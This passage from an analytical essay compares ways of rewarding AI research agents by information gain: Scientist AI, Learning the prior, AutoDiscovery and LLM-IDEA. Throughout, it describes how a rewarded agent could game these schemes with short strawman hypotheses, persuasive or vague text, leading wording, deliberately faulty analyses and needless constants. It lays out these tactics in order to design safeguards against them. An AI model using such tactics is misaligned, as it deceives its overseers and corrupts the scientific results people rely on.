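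A similar argument would suggest that a disinterested predictor is unlikely to inflate the particular strawmen that favor an outside agent. But the theorem covers dangers that arise within the predictor, not those that arise when someone builds it into an agentic system. An agent rewarded according to the predictor's credences could still search for questions the predictor gets wrong.

In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues also want the system to treat "someone wrote X" and "X is true" as different statements. A strawman in the laboratory notebook would then be evidence that the agent wrote it, and repeating it would give the system no reason to find it more credible.

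### People as judges of the prior

Paul Christiano's *Learning the prior* (2020), a proposal from AI alignment research, replaces the length term with human judgement. Its starting point is that a neural network trained on one set of cases may generalise to new ones in ways that no person would endorse, because the network's implicit prior differs from ours. So a machine searches for a text Z, in effect a description of how the relevant part of the world works, that maximises

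log prior(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z), summing over the known cases

where x is a case and y the correct answer. People supply both terms. They judge how plausible Z is before seeing the data, and they predict each y from x with the help of Z. A model then learns to imitate the predictions that people make with the best Z, and applies them to new cases.

This is the two-part code with a person's judgment in place of the character count. The agent gains nothing from padding, private primitives, short library names or hidden files, because nobody is measuring length. A person can also catch the strawman that defeats every length measure. For example, a chemist can say that "no effect" is a serious hypothesis about a new drug but a silly one about boiling water, although it takes 18 bits in both cases.

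The author of Z can instead persuade. The search favours texts that people find plausible, including some that are merely well written, and the person who reads Z can also interpret a vague passage generously. People would also have to judge plausibility in bits. If an exception added to Z raises the probability of one known answer from 1% to 99%, Z gains 6.6 bits. A judge who finds the exception only ten times less plausible subtracts 3.3 bits, so adding it still improves Z's score. Few people can tell a one-in-a-thousand claim from a one-in-a-million claim by feel, and these errors accumulate in a text with hundreds of exceptions.

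For anything as large as a scientific field, Z would also be too long for anyone to read. Christiano suggests having a model represent Z and answer questions about it, with other AI systems helping people check the answers. The judgement then also depends on those other systems.

The proposal does not reward refutation. If a trainer took only the proposal's human prior and used it in an information reward, the agent would be rewarded for strawmen that people find plausible but that it privately knows to be false. These are harder to write than strawmen that only need to be short, and when the agent succeeds, the experiment at least corrects a belief that somebody held.

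### Surprise as the reward

*AutoDiscovery*, by Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), has no length prior and rewards changes in a language model's beliefs. A model proposes a hypothesis about a dataset, then writes and runs the analysis that tests it. The system asks a language model many times whether the hypothesis is true, first without the result and then with it. The share of yes answers, adjusted for the limited number of samples, gives the belief before and after. A tree search uses the distance between the two beliefs to decide which line of hypotheses to extend. If one treats the unadjusted shares as credences, a fall from 27 yeses in 30 to 3 in 30 is a distance of 2.54 bits.

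Across 21 datasets, this search produced 5% to 29% more findings that surprised the language model than the competing methods did. Human experts also found about two thirds of the system's discoveries surprising.

Refuting a strawman that nobody believes earns little under this scheme. If only one of the model's 30 answers beforehand supports a claim, refuting it hardly changes the model's belief, whatever the claim's length. But an agent rewarded for surprise can pick popular misconceptions, which is fairly harmless the first time, or phrase a claim so that the model tends to agree with it before seeing the result. Worst of all, it can get the analysis wrong. A bug that reverses the sign of an effect produces a very surprising result, so selecting for surprise also selects for errors. In AutoDiscovery the reward only guides a search. If someone trained the proposing model on it, a frozen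 copy would have to supply the beliefs, as with measured length, and someone would have to rerun the analysis independently.

### Credences that nothing depends on

*LLM-IDEA* (Shetty and Braga-Neto, 2026) lets agents report their own credences but keeps these out of the decisions. Five language-model roles propose hypotheses, and each returns a "posterior" over a handful of candidates. The format requires only that the numbers be non-negative and add up to one. The prompts also push the numbers in particular directions. The contrarian is told that a peaked posterior is suspicious, while another role has to concentrate its credence on candidates that already have support. The numbers therefore reflect these instructions more than Bayes' rule, and an agent that could earn a reward by changing them could easily do so.

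A program without a language model ranks the experiments. It calculates how much each prediction changes when each constant in the proposed model changes a little, and looks for combinations of changes that leave every prediction the same. When a patient swallows a drug, for example, the fraction absorbed and the volume in which the drug spreads affect its concentration in the blood only through their ratio. Sampling the blood four times as often, or for three days instead of one, can't separate the two. The program recommended adding an intravenous dose, which does separate them because all of it reaches the blood.

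The program can also prove that no experiment of the current kind will help, in which case evidence from such experiments cannot correct the prior. In two simulated worlds in the DiscoverPhysics benchmark, graders gave the top mark for describing a force with a "fractional operator" instead of an ordinary power law. Shetty and Braga-Neto show that the two descriptions give the same force in every permitted experiment. All 15 results that predicted the motion accurately in those worlds failed the explanation grade, compared with 5 of 9 in worlds without this problem. These experiments can't change the odds that a length prior assigns to two such descriptions, so the scoring rule should merge them into one behaviour class instead of waiting for data to separate them.

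The program can still choose only from the experiments that the language model supplies. In a small live test, the model had two options when its data could not settle the question, and it selected the useful one in three of five calls. In the other two calls, none of the experiments available to the program could help, so better ranking would have made no difference.

Shetty and Braga-Neto also compared rules for choosing experiments, using the same candidate experiments for each rule, on 62 known systems of equations. The typical error in the recovered constants was 0.0019 under their own rule, 0.0028 when choosing by disagreement and 0.0088 when choosing at random. Expected information gain was statistically indistinguishable from their rule. A classical criterion that minimises the average uncertainty of the constants had the lowest error, 0.0016. Information gain is therefore a reasonable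 way to choose experiments when nobody can gain by writing the alternative hypotheses.

The proposing agents receive no reward for the program's verdicts, and giving them one would bring the strawman back in another form. The program gives a full point for each combination of constants that an experiment makes measurable. An agent could therefore earn a point by adding a needless term that acts only above 90 degrees, then proposing a single measurement at 95 degrees to show that its constant is zero.

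### What each arrangement removes

| Arrangement | Who sets the credences | Manipulations it removes | Manipulations and errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with a length prior | The scoring rule, from the agent's text | Long strawmen, if the rewriter and the fixed language work | Short strawmen; choosing experiments that leave the prior uncorrected |
| Scientist AI | Length in a fixed language, then data | Any reward for strawmen, padding or paraphrases | Theories the generator misses; claims that the language makes too short |
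| Learning the prior | People | All tricks with length, primitives and uncounted files | Persuasive or vague text; text too long for people to check |
| AutoDiscovery | A language model, asked before and after the result | Tricks with length; refuting claims that the model already doubts | Leading wording; faulty analyses |
| LLM-IDEA | The agents, but the ranking of experiments ignores their numbers | Any benefit from a false credence | Needless constants, if someone rewards the ranking; poor candidate experiments |

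A trainer can combine these arrangements. The agent that proposes experiments could earn the information gain, while a second system writes the rival hypotheses and earns a reward for how well they predict the results. A strawman that gives the actual result a probability of 0.1 would earn its author 3.17 bits less than a serious hypothesis that gives it 0.9. The two systems need separate parameters as well as separate rewards, because if they share parameters, every update that improves the experiments also changes the hypotheses.
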